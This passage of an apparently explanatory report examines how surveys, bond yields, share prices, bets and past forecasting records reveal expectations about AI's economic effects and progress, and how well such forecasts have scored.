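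Some choices in the calculation may also make disagreement about AI look smaller than it is. Combining the slow and moderate scenarios counts a dispute about which is likelier as a dispute about effects. This probably matters little, because economists expected growth to differ by only 0.6 points between the two scenarios, and the dispute would therefore account for perhaps 1 or 2 percent of the variance. A more serious problem is that Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10 percent when they pooled the forecasts, to prevent a few extreme answers from dominating. The cap reduces the influence of people who expect explosive growth, whose forecasts depend most on AI progress.

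### Is the dispute about AI or about economics?

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters mostly agree on how AI spreads and how easily it can replace human work, but disagree about how capable it will become. That would explain why Acemoglu, who assumed AI roughly like today's, expects AI to have such a small economic effect. Karger and colleagues present their variance calculation as evidence against Cunningham's view.

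An Anthropic survey, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), seems to support Cunningham. It compared the company's staff with American adults. 91 percent of staff and 39 percent of adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-worthy discovery by 2030. More than half of staff, but only 5 percent of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then. People who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups.

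A Korean account of the research, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), adds that 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff answered in August 2026. The two groups had similar views of what AI can do now. The researchers concluded that the groups seem to differ in their experiences of AI, not in their theories of the labour market. When the researchers entered each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, the median growth rate for 2030 was 5.4 percent for American adults and 17.1 percent for staff.

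These growth rates can't show whether the two groups agree about economics. The same model converted everyone's answers into growth, so any difference in the results had to come from beliefs about AI. When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public for their own growth forecasts, the median was 2.4 percent for the years to 2030, and 3.5 percent even with rapid progress. The model turned the public's beliefs about AI into 5.4 percent growth. The periods and samples differ, but the model's assumptions about economic effects are clearly stronger than the public's.

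The link between respondents' answers about their own jobs and about unemployment is better evidence for Cunningham, because respondents supplied both answers themselves. But it is evidence about jobs, and people who agree that automation raises unemployment can still disagree about growth. Beliefs about how much time AI saves were also the largest contributor to the growth gap. Among adults who use AI at work, 26 percent said it cuts a task to a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 59 percent of staff. Part of that difference comes from the work itself, since AI is especially good at writing software.

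The samples differ too. Karger and colleagues had only 27 respondents from the AI industry, from many companies, while everyone on Anthropic's staff works for a leading developer and has a stake in its success. Anthropic's survey also came at least six months later, after the release of several more capable models. People at one company who expect very fast progress could disagree with the public mainly about how fast AI will improve, even if economists disagree with one another mainly about its effects.

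But adding people who expect faster progress would reverse the result only if they also expected much larger economic effects. Suppose half the economists had given rapid progress an 80 percent chance instead of 14 percent. If they still thought it would raise growth by only 1 percentage point, disagreement about progress would account for less than 5 percent of the variance.

That disagreement could be about economics, or it could again be about AI. "Rapid progress" includes AI that barely meets the standard as well as AI far beyond it, and people who expect 20 percent growth may be imagining the second kind. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but doubt that it explains much, because most respondents who departed from the description did so in the same way, by assuming better software and worse robots than it specified.

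Their evidence is convincing for the economists they surveyed, who largely agree that even very capable AI will not transform growth soon but differ about the details. It is much weaker for the public debate between economists and AI companies, because the sample included very few people who expect explosive growth. A survey could test Cunningham's claim more directly by asking AI company staff and economists to forecast growth under the same precise description of AI, including what it costs to run and what robots can do. If the two groups then gave similar answers, Cunningham would be right.

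### The same question in different words

Small changes in wording can move a forecast by decades. A 2023 survey of AI researchers produced forecasts of 2047 for machines doing every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. AI Impacts, the research project behind the survey, defined both as machines doing the work better and more cheaply than people, but one question was about tasks and the other about occupations.

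Slow adoption explains less of this gap than it might seem to, because respondents to both questions were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, and the two dates should be about the same.

AI Impacts randomly assigned the two questions to different researchers, so no individual had to hold both views, and the wording very likely caused the gap. One possible reason is that the question about occupations came after others about particular jobs, including one that the respondent expected to be among the last automated. A person who has just thought about surgeons or novelists may find full automation harder to imagine than someone asked about "every task". This helps explain the direction of the gap, but it doesn't show which date is closer to the truth.

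Forecasts also depend on whether experts are asked for a date or a probability. AI Impacts asked some researchers for the year by which they thought AI had a 50 percent chance of reaching a milestone, and others for the chance that it would do so within a given number of years. The second group's answers tended to imply later dates. Someone with no clear view might answer "20 percent" for almost any period, and fitting a curve to low percentages for the next few decades produces a distant date.

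Anyone who quotes the 2047 date should therefore also quote 2116, since the earlier date alone suggests that experts expect general AI within a generation, and the later one alone makes it look like a problem for the next century. Because two wordings in the same survey can produce such different dates, a change of a few years between surveys with different questions is weak evidence that anyone has changed their mind.

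### Turning many answers into one

Researchers must also decide how to combine the answers. Suppose three people give chances of 90, 45 and 45 percent that machines will be able to do every task by 2050. The average is 60 percent, so the combined forecast reaches even odds before 2050. The median is 45 percent, so the median person expects even odds only after 2050. Both summaries are correct, but they measure different things, and readers can't tell from a headline such as "experts expect AI by this date" which one the researchers used.

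AI Impacts asked each researcher for three dates, each paired with a probability, fitted a smooth curve through each set of answers, and averaged the curves. The 50 percent date is when the average curve reaches 50 percent. Because the curves fill in everything between and beyond the three answers, the method can give precise-looking probabilities for years that nobody was asked about.

Karger and colleagues used medians for their main results. The upper end of their range is the median of the values that respondents thought had a 10 percent chance of being exceeded. For economists' forecasts of growth in 2050 with rapid progress, this was 7 percent. When they pooled everyone's distributions instead, it was 8.4 percent. Pooling produces a wider range because it includes disagreement between people as well as each person's uncertainty.

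They chose medians partly because research shows that pooled ranges can be too wide even when each person's range is about right. But the pooled range has an advantage for a government preparing for extreme outcomes, because it includes the views of the minority who expect them. The pooled forecasts for rapid progress give about a one in seven chance that fewer than 45 percent of American adults will be in the labour force by 2050. The median economist put the chance at slightly less than one in ten.

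Weighting the respondents also changed the results. Junior and European economists were more likely to take part, so Karger and colleagues gave more weight to senior and North American ones. This lowered the economists' growth forecast for 2050 if AI progresses rapidly from 4.0 to 3.5 percent, and their forecast for labor force participation from 58 to 55 percent. Their overall growth forecast was 2.5 percent either way, so the weights removed a third of the extra growth they expected from rapid progress. Weighting was a sensible way to address a known imbalance, but it can't correct for differences the researchers didn't measure, such as a greater interest in AI among people willing to spend eight hours on the survey.

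### Votes mistaken for probabilities

A one-off survey can't show whether people have changed their minds. So the Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy researchers every month for three years. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer the surveys. By February 2026, the panel had 231 experts, several of them from leading AI companies.

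LEAP's median date for AGI, under its own definition, is 2050, which is close to AI Impacts' 2047 and 66 years earlier than 2116. The agreement with 2047 is not strong confirmation, because the surveys asked different people about different definitions in different years.

Survey questions can also mislead readers. In June 2025, the panel asked experts to predict what share of a future panel would choose each of the three scenarios as the best description of AI at the end of 2030. On average, they predicted 30 percent for slow progress, 48 percent for moderate and 22 percent for rapid. Some early accounts of LEAP reported such predicted votes as probabilities of the scenarios themselves and later had to be corrected.

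The difference is easy to miss because both kinds of answer are percentages that add up to 100. Suppose one expert is certain that AI progress will be moderate but expects a fifth of the panel to call it rapid anyway. That expert would answer 20 percent for rapid progress while giving it no chance of being the most popular choice. Another expert might be sure that the panel will be unanimous but have no idea which scenario it will choose. That expert could also answer 20 percent for rapid progress, but would mean a one in five chance that the whole panel chooses it.

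Karger and colleagues avoided this confusion by asking for the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice. That probability also depends on how future experts will interpret the scenarios, so it is not quite the probability of rapid progress. If people get used to impressive AI, a panel in 2030 might choose "moderate" for systems that respondents in 2025 would have called rapid. Karger and colleagues also showed respondents the average votes predicted in June 2025, which could have pulled their answers towards those figures.

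In February 2026, LEAP's members answered a shorter version of the same survey. The median economist on the panel gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, compared with 10 percent in the original sample. Superforecasters on the panel gave it 15 percent, also up from 10. Karger and colleagues take this as early evidence that people were starting to expect faster progress. But the samples contained different people, so part of the increase may reflect who answered. The predicted votes from June 2025 can't serve as a baseline either, because they were responses to a different question.

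LEAP's economists came to expect faster AI progress, but their median forecast for growth by 2030 was still 2.5 percent a year. Their median forecast for the rapid-progress scenario was 3.0 percent, slightly lower than the 3.3 percent in the original survey. The computer scientists on the panel expected 5 percent in the same scenario. The two groups therefore disagreed about AI's economic effects even after reading the same description of AI, which supports the main finding of Karger and colleagues. However, the computer scientists may also have pictured more powerful AI when they read it.

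## Reading expectations from market prices and bets

Investors lose money when they misjudge the future, whereas economists who answer a survey earn the same whether their forecasts are good or bad. Some economists therefore infer expectations about AI's effects from market prices, especially the real interest rate, which is the return on a safe loan after inflation.

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now, and some will want to borrow, so lenders can charge more. Economists express this in the Ramsey rule:

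r = d + cg

Here r is the real interest rate, d is impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, and c is how strongly people prefer smooth consumption to having little now and plenty later. With d at 1 percent, the rule gives these rates:

| Expected growth | c = 0.5 | c = 1 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 10% | 6% | 11% | 21% |
| 30% | 16% | 31% | 61% |

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) use this logic to forecast when AI will transform the economy. They consider two extreme outcomes, growth above 30 percent a year and human extinction. Expecting either would raise real interest rates, because people have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or to die soon. A 2 percent annual risk of extinction has the same effect as people discounting the future by an extra 2 percentage points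 a year. A very high real rate would therefore be a sign that investors expected one of these outcomes, but it wouldn't show which one.

Real rates are far from those levels. On 3 December 2026, ten-year Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), American government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices, yielded 2.95 percent above inflation (Lange 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*). If d is 1 percent and c is 1, that yield implies expected growth of just under 2 percent a year. The same yield implies 3.9 percent if c is 0.5 and about 1 percent if c is 2.

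When Chow and colleagues first posted their argument in January 2023, they concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong. Yields have risen a good deal since. A 30-year TIPS auction in August 2026 produced a real yield of 2.973 percent, the highest for that term since October 2001 (Enna, 2026, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*). Halperin still stands by the argument. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, he described a 30-year real rate of 2.75 percent as within historical norms. He thinks such rates are evidence against growth of 10 or 30 percent within a decade or two, but admits that growth of 5 percent would be hard to detect in them.

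### How much AI growth a 3 percent yield allows

The simple Ramsey rule treats future growth as certain. In the fuller version, which Chow and colleagues also use, a bond's price depends on how much an extra dollar will be worth to people in each possible future. An extra dollar will hardly matter to people made rich by explosive growth, so nearly all of the bond's value comes from futures with ordinary growth. A modest chance of explosive growth therefore raises interest rates much less than it raises average expected growth.

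The next table applies this version with d at 1 percent and c at 1. Growth is either 2 percent or 30 percent a year for the whole life of the bond.

| Chance of 30 percent growth | Ten-year real rate | Thirty-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| 25% | 5.7% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 9.3% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 31% | 31% |

Today's yields show that investors are not confident of explosive growth this decade. Whether the yields are compatible with investors seeing a 10 percent chance of it depends on what the real rate would be without AI, which nobody knows. If that rate would be 3 percent, the current ten-year yield implies that investors see no chance of explosive growth. If it would be 2 percent, the yield is consistent with a chance of about 10 percent.

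The link between growth and interest rates has some support in past data. Chow and colleagues compared yields on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with later growth, and found that higher real rates came before faster growth. They also found that real rates rose with expected growth in professional forecasts from 89 countries. But forecasters expected nothing like 30 percent growth in any of these countries, so applying the results to an AI boom means extrapolating far beyond the data.

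The link between expected growth and real interest rates could also fail in a boom. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Growth can mean more of the same goods or entirely new ones, and Philip Trammell has shown that new goods can keep extra money valuable however rich people become. Someone who expects AI to produce a treatment for ageing in 2040 has good reason to save for it. Chow and colleagues accept that real rates might then not rise at all, although a risk of extinction would still raise them.

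### Bond yields around AI model releases

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) study how interest rates change when investors learn something about AI, rather than the level of rates. The latest version of the paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. Because outsiders sometimes see a model early, they tracked government bond yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after. To test whether the changes could be due to chance, they repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years.

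Yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Andrews and Farboodi also sorted the releases by whether the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier or later around each release. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner, but did not change significantly around the other 13.

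The evidence is good but not overwhelming. In a shorter window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, falls this large across all releases would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time, after correcting for testing many bonds at once. In the full window, the figure is 13 percent. Releases were also so frequent in 2025 that nearly every trading day that year was within three weeks of one, leaving few ordinary days for comparison.

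The fall in yields is puzzling because good news about AI should have raised them if investors expected AI to speed up growth. In a simple model with c set to 2, the fall implies that the average release lowered either expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the annual chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the reduction in expected growth would total almost 1.5 points. Andrews and Farboodi find these effects surprisingly large and consider other explanations.

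One explanation is that the gains may go to a few owners. Suppose AI raises shareholders' income from 50 to 80 and lowers everyone else's from 50 to 40. Total income rises by 20 percent, but if the people whose decisions set the price of safe bonds are mostly in the second group, they will save more and yields will fall. A related explanation is that rich households save more of their income, so an AI boom that enriches them increases the supply of savings. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download. That would fit the first explanation if open models spread the gains more widely, though the two kinds of release also differ in other ways.

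Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, dispute the pessimistic reading for a different reason. They argue that faster growth would raise tax revenue and make American government debt safer, so investors would accept a lower yield on it. If this were the explanation, the price of insurance against an American default should have fallen, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern.

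Economic theory doesn't settle whether expectations of advanced AI should raise or lower interest rates. In Maresca (2025), *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, households compete to build up wealth before advanced AI arrives, which can push one-year rates to between 10 and 16 percent. A later paper by the same economist shows how AI could lower rates by enriching people who own risky assets. The bond study is evidence that investors take AI's effects on the whole economy seriously, but turning it into a growth forecast requires choosing among these models.

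### Other forces that move yields

Real yields rose during 2026 while AI companies kept releasing better models. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, shows that the increase in ten-year yields since February came mostly from real rates rather than expected inflation. Under the Ramsey rule, that could reflect higher growth expectations. But Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, links the increase to heavy borrowing by governments and AI companies. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025, according to 金融界's *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率* (2026).

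Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits rather than AI borrowing for keeping bond yields up. If AI borrowing had been the cause, yields should have fallen when AI shares dropped sharply in the first week of November, but they barely moved. This is a sensible test, though it covers only one week. MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026) reports that yields did tumble in October as AI shares fell, then rose again because investors feared that the Federal Reserve would raise rates. Even the October fall in yields is ambiguous, since investors may have expected less growth or may have wanted a safe place for their money.

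Policy announcements can move bond yields as much as AI news does. In August, the Treasury's announcement that it would buy back more long-term debt briefly lowered 30-year yields by about 0.09 percentage points, according to Enna. That is close to the average fall around an AI release.

Another objection is that few investors trade on beliefs about the distant future, though they could profit from such trades without waiting for that future to arrive. The bond in the August auction first went on sale in February, at a real yield of 2.473 percent. Six months later, its yield was half a percentage point higher and its price before inflation adjustment was about a tenth lower. Anyone who had bet on higher yields could have taken a profit then. But such a trade pays only if other investors change their minds soon, and a trader who is right about 2040 could lose money for years first. A trader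 who expects extinction benefits only if other investors start to worry early enough for the trader to spend the profits.

### Share prices and spending plans

Share prices are harder to turn into a growth forecast than bond yields. If profits grow at the same rate as the economy forever, and investors ignore risk, a share is worth next year's profit divided by r − g. Substituting the Ramsey rule gives:

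price ÷ next year's profit = 1 / (d + (c − 1)g)

If d is 1 percent and c is 2, shares are worth 33 times next year's profit when growth is 2 percent, but only 9 times when it is 10 percent, because investors' heavier discounting of future profits outweighs the faster growth. The two effects cancel out when c is 1, and faster growth raises share prices when c is below 1. Chow and colleagues therefore consider share prices an ambiguous guide to AI, especially since a risk of extinction would lower them. Andrews and Farboodi found no lasting reaction to the model releases in either the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, or the shares of the chip maker Nvidia.

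A company's share price depends on how much of AI's benefit the company can keep. If ten companies sell equally good bookkeeping AI, competition may push its price down to the cost of the computing. The small firms that buy it would then gain a great deal, and the AI companies' shareholders would gain very little. A company can also become more profitable by taking customers from its rivals, without any increase in total output.

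In a November 2026 forecast, Vicky Redwood of the consultancy Capital Economics separates profits from growth in this way. As Ma (2026) reports in *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*, the largest technology companies are spending about $800 billion this year and may spend $1 trillion or more in 2027. Redwood calculates that AI revenue from outside customers would have to grow tenfold by 2030 to justify this spending. She expects investment to grow more slowly in 2027 and fall by about 10 percent in 2028. She also expects the S&P 500 to be 12 percent lower at the end of 2027 than in early November 2026. Yet she expects AI to raise American productivity by about 1 percent a year for several years, more than Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points and far more than Acemoglu's 0.07.

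Tenfold growth in four years is 78 percent a year. The revenue of frontier AI companies has recently grown much faster than that, so the target is not out of reach. But Redwood thinks meeting it would require much more disruption to existing businesses and jobs than has happened so far.

Economists polled by the Financial Times and the University of Chicago's Booth School at the end of November also worry about AI investment. Their most common answer was that the next American recession would start in 2029 or later, and they considered a collapse in AI spending the most likely cause, according to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026). The answer about the cause assumes that a recession happens. The companies themselves plan to spend $500 billion more than in 2026.

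Those plans are evidence that executives expect large profits from AI, or fear falling behind. In a race where the winner takes most of the market, a company may keep investing even if it expects the industry as a whole to lose money. Andrews and Farboodi cite Wachter and Wachter, who infer high growth expectations from AI spending, along with great uncertainty. The bond market gives no clear sign of such growth, perhaps because bondholders disagree with the executives, or because the executives expect profits without much growth.

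### Prediction markets and the 15 percent wager

A prediction market lets people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. Each contract isolates a single question, unlike a bond yield. Few forecasts of AI's long-run economic effects have such a price. Metaculus users forecast when world output will first grow by more than 30 percent in a year, but they stake no money, and Andrews and Farboodi counted only 144 participants in June 2026, compared with over 1,900 for the site's question on general AI.

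Private bets fill some of the gap. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) describes a wager on whether American output per person, adjusted for inflation, will rise by at least 15 percent in a single year by the end of 2033. The rise is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession isn't enough. The philosopher Will MacAskill and Dwarkesh Patel are betting that it will, and the economists Benjamin Moll and Robin Hanson that it won't. Moll pays $80,000 if he loses and receives $20,000 if he wins.

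These odds of four to one against imply a probability of 20 percent, because at that chance both sides break even:

0.2 × $80,000 = 0.8 × $20,000

The 20 percent chance of a boom implied by the wager need not be anyone's actual estimate. If the participants care only about the money, those betting on the boom think the chance is higher and their opponents think it is lower. They may also be betting because they enjoy the argument or want publicity for their views.

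The odds also depend on how much the bettors would value a dollar after a boom. If output per person jumps by 15 percent, the winners may already be rich from it. Suppose a dollar would then be worth half as much to both sides. The break-even probability rises from 20 percent to 33 percent, so someone who thinks a boom has a 30 percent chance should bet against it. The same reasoning explains why a chance of explosive growth has so little effect on bond prices.

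A market contract on this question would have a further problem, because buyers would have to pay now and wait. At a 20 percent probability and an interest rate of 4 percent, a contract that pays $1 in seven years is worth

$0.20 / 1.04⁷ ≈ $0.15

Anyone who read the 15-cent price as a 15 percent probability would underestimate the traders' 20 percent by a quarter. The opposite contract, which pays if there is no boom, would be worth about 61 cents. If the market always sells the pair for $1 and pays no interest, buying the no-boom contract makes sense only when the boom contract costs at least 39 cents. The boom contract could therefore trade anywhere between 15 and 39 cents even if everyone agreed on 20 percent, because nobody could profit by correcting the price. Paying traders interest on their stakes would largely solve this problem. The private wager avoids it if both sides pay only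 at the end.

Bond yields could not confirm the wager's odds. Assuming c is 1, if investors saw a 20 percent chance of a single year of 15 percent growth by 2033, with ordinary growth otherwise, the ten-year real yield would be about 0.2 points higher. In November 2026 it rose by more than that in ten days, from 2.63 to 2.92 percent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026).

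## How past technology and AI forecasts have scored

Surveys and market prices show what people expect. Researchers judge how far to trust those expectations by comparing old forecasts with what happened.

### Scoring a probability

The usual measure for a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If a forecaster gives an 80 percent chance that Congress will require AI audits by the end of 2027, the possible scores are:

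Congress requires audits: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04

Congress does not: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who answers 50 percent to every question gets 0.25. Exaggerating confidence makes the score worse. If events that a forecaster puts at 80 percent happen 80 percent of the time, the average score is 0.16, but rounding those answers up to 100 percent would raise it to 0.20.

To score well, forecasters have to be calibrated and also give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't, as *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) explains. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecast of 30 percent every day is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points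 out that a perfect record of predicting sunrise wouldn't be impressive, so forecasters need to be compared on the same questions.

Nobody can score the forecast "AI will transform bookkeeping", because it has no date and no measure of transformation. Organisers of forecasting tournaments therefore word their questions precisely, but according to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024), neatly defined questions leave out much of the messiness of real decisions.

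### Forecasts made decades ahead

Few people recorded probabilities for events 20 or 30 years away, so studies of long-range forecasts mostly rely on judges to decide whether the predictions came true. The best-known forecasts of this kind are in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright graded the list in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). He averaged the ratings of eight experts, who independently scored each forecast on a five-point scale from a remarkable success to "What were they thinking?"

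According to a review by Muehlhauser (2017), about 45 percent of the forecasts counted as accurate. The share was about 80 percent in computing and communications and 50 percent or less in each of the other eight fields. The judges gave some of their best ratings to forecasts of pervasive computer use in business and satellite broadcasts received at home, and some of their worst to forecasts of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

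Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on their list. If that means they gave each innovation a 90 percent chance, their Brier score was about 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50 percent every time. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident, though their wording is somewhat ambiguous. It is harder to tell whether getting 45 percent right was a poor result for 1967, because nobody asked other experts about the same innovations at the time.

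Later studies also found that computing is easier to forecast than most technology. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, had experts assess 1990s predictions about the military technology of 2020. The average accuracy was 0.76, and predictions about gathering and processing information were significantly more accurate than those about physical effects. Fye et al. (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine forecast attributes and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Shorter-range forecasts and those based on quantitative methods were more accurate. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. The forecasts were as likely to put an event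 too late as too early.

Lenient grading may explain part of these results. Kott and Perconti report that 89 percent of the military forecasts named directions of research that had materialised or "remain promising", but a technology can remain promising for half a century without anyone building it. Judges also know what happened, so they can easily read a vague phrase as describing something that now exists. Albright's judges disagreed most about loosely worded items such as new techniques for keeping fit.

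The choice of which old forecasts to grade can also skew the results, because famous or striking ones are easier to find. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, avoids this problem by grading every prediction it makes for the following year. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong, a success rate of 48 percent, or 57 percent with half credit for those partly right. However, the forecasters still chose their own questions and graded their own answers.

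For general AI, this older record is mildly encouraging about forecasts of what computers will do. The evidence on robots is mixed. Fye et al. found that forecasts about computers and about autonomous and robotic technologies were more accurate than the rest, but Kott and Perconti found physical technologies harder to forecast. The record contains almost no evidence on economic effects. Kahn and Wiener were right that businesses everywhere would use computers, but knowing that in 1967 would not have told anyone how much computers would add to productivity.

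### The 2022 tournament

A better-designed test began in June 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They gave probabilities for 172 questions and tried to persuade one another. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* analyses the 38 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what happened.

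| AI result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On a yes-or-no question, a forecast of 2.3 percent for something that happens gets a Brier score of 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. In an earlier experiment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, which Sarma and colleagues describe, forecasters also underestimated AI benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Machine learning researchers improved in the second year, but superforecasters still underestimated progress.

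These forecasters underestimated progress in software but overestimated it in industrial equipment. They expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes (superforecasters) or 0.60 million tonnes (experts) of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram, and it cost $7.50. If that pattern holds, forecasts that treat chatbots and household robots as a single technology will be wrong about both.

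Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two trivial algorithms, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy a great deal, possibly enough to beat the no-change algorithm but not the trend algorithm. The institute explains that many questions concerned rare events, which did not occur, or quantities that change slowly.

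The most accurate participants in the tournament held no consistent position on the risks of the coming century, and the correlations between short-range accuracy and long-range views were all close to zero. The tournament's designers had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range views to trust. The evidence is limited, because with only 38 questions luck could have affected the scores a lot, and the tournament could have missed a modest link between skill and long-range views. Still, the result gives no support for defending a forecast for 2050 by pointing to a good record on next year's questions.

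More of the questions will resolve in 2030, including several about the economy, such as labour force participation in rich countries and the share of American GDP that comes from software and information services. They will be a rare chance to score probabilities given eight years in advance.

### AI forecasts since 2024

Forecasters have had time to learn from these mistakes, but many have repeated them. The monthly expert panel LEAP began asking about AI in 2025, and within months AI progress had outpaced several of its forecasts for the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes one of these forecasts, and Todd (2026) describes others in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

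| Measure | Typical forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hard programming problems solved (LiveCodeBench Pro) | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| METR's 80 percent time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

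The programming result is less dramatic than it looks. One reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so solving five was enough for 33 percent. The four best earlier models had solved one each, but together they had solved three different problems. AI still reached the score forecast for 2030 almost five years early, and Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53 percent.

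Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines, was on the panel and also scored his own forecasts. He had expected more progress than most, and predicted that AI would score 32 percent on the difficult FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026. AI reached 40 percent a year before that date and 94 percent by September 2026. Todd gives two reasons why his forecast was too low. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also thought of benchmark scores in percentage points. At low scores, progress looks more like repeated doubling, so if scores rose from 2 to 4 percent over some period, a similar period starting at 10 percent is more likely to bring them to 20 than to 12.

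Not all forecasters have underestimated AI progress. At the start of 2025, 421 people, mostly recruited through a newsletter about AI, forecast the year's progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. They overestimated one software engineering benchmark, forecasting 88 percent when the result was 81, and underestimated a cybersecurity one, forecasting 62 percent when the result was 82. People who already expect rapid progress can evidently forecast benchmarks well a year ahead. But those who expected such machines by 2030 did no better than those who expected them later, which is another sign that one-year accuracy is weak evidence for long-range views.

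Even this group expected leading AI companies to have annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, about half the actual $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that a correct one would have raised a typical optimistic forecast only to about $19 billion. Many respondents assumed revenue would double or triple each year, but it grew faster.

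The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers, and their median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Millennium problem on the equations of fluid flow, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd had given a 7 percent chance of a Millennium solution by the end of 2027. He had thought novel insights might be much harder for AI than difficult problems with known answers.

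A median forecast of 2054 allows some chance of success by 2026, so this single event doesn't prove that the researchers were badly calibrated. The Olympiad, FrontierMath and the Millennium problem shouldn't count as three independent failures, since forecasters who underestimated AI's mathematical ability would have been wrong about all three. But forecasters also made errors about coding, revenue and use at work, and nearly all the wrong forecasts were too slow. Random error would have made more of them too fast.

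### Two scenarios, claim by claim

Detailed scenarios are harder to score than benchmark forecasts because their claims are qualitative and lack probabilities. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) still graded every prediction for 2022 to 2024 in Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario.

| Year described | Totally correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Totally incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
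| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
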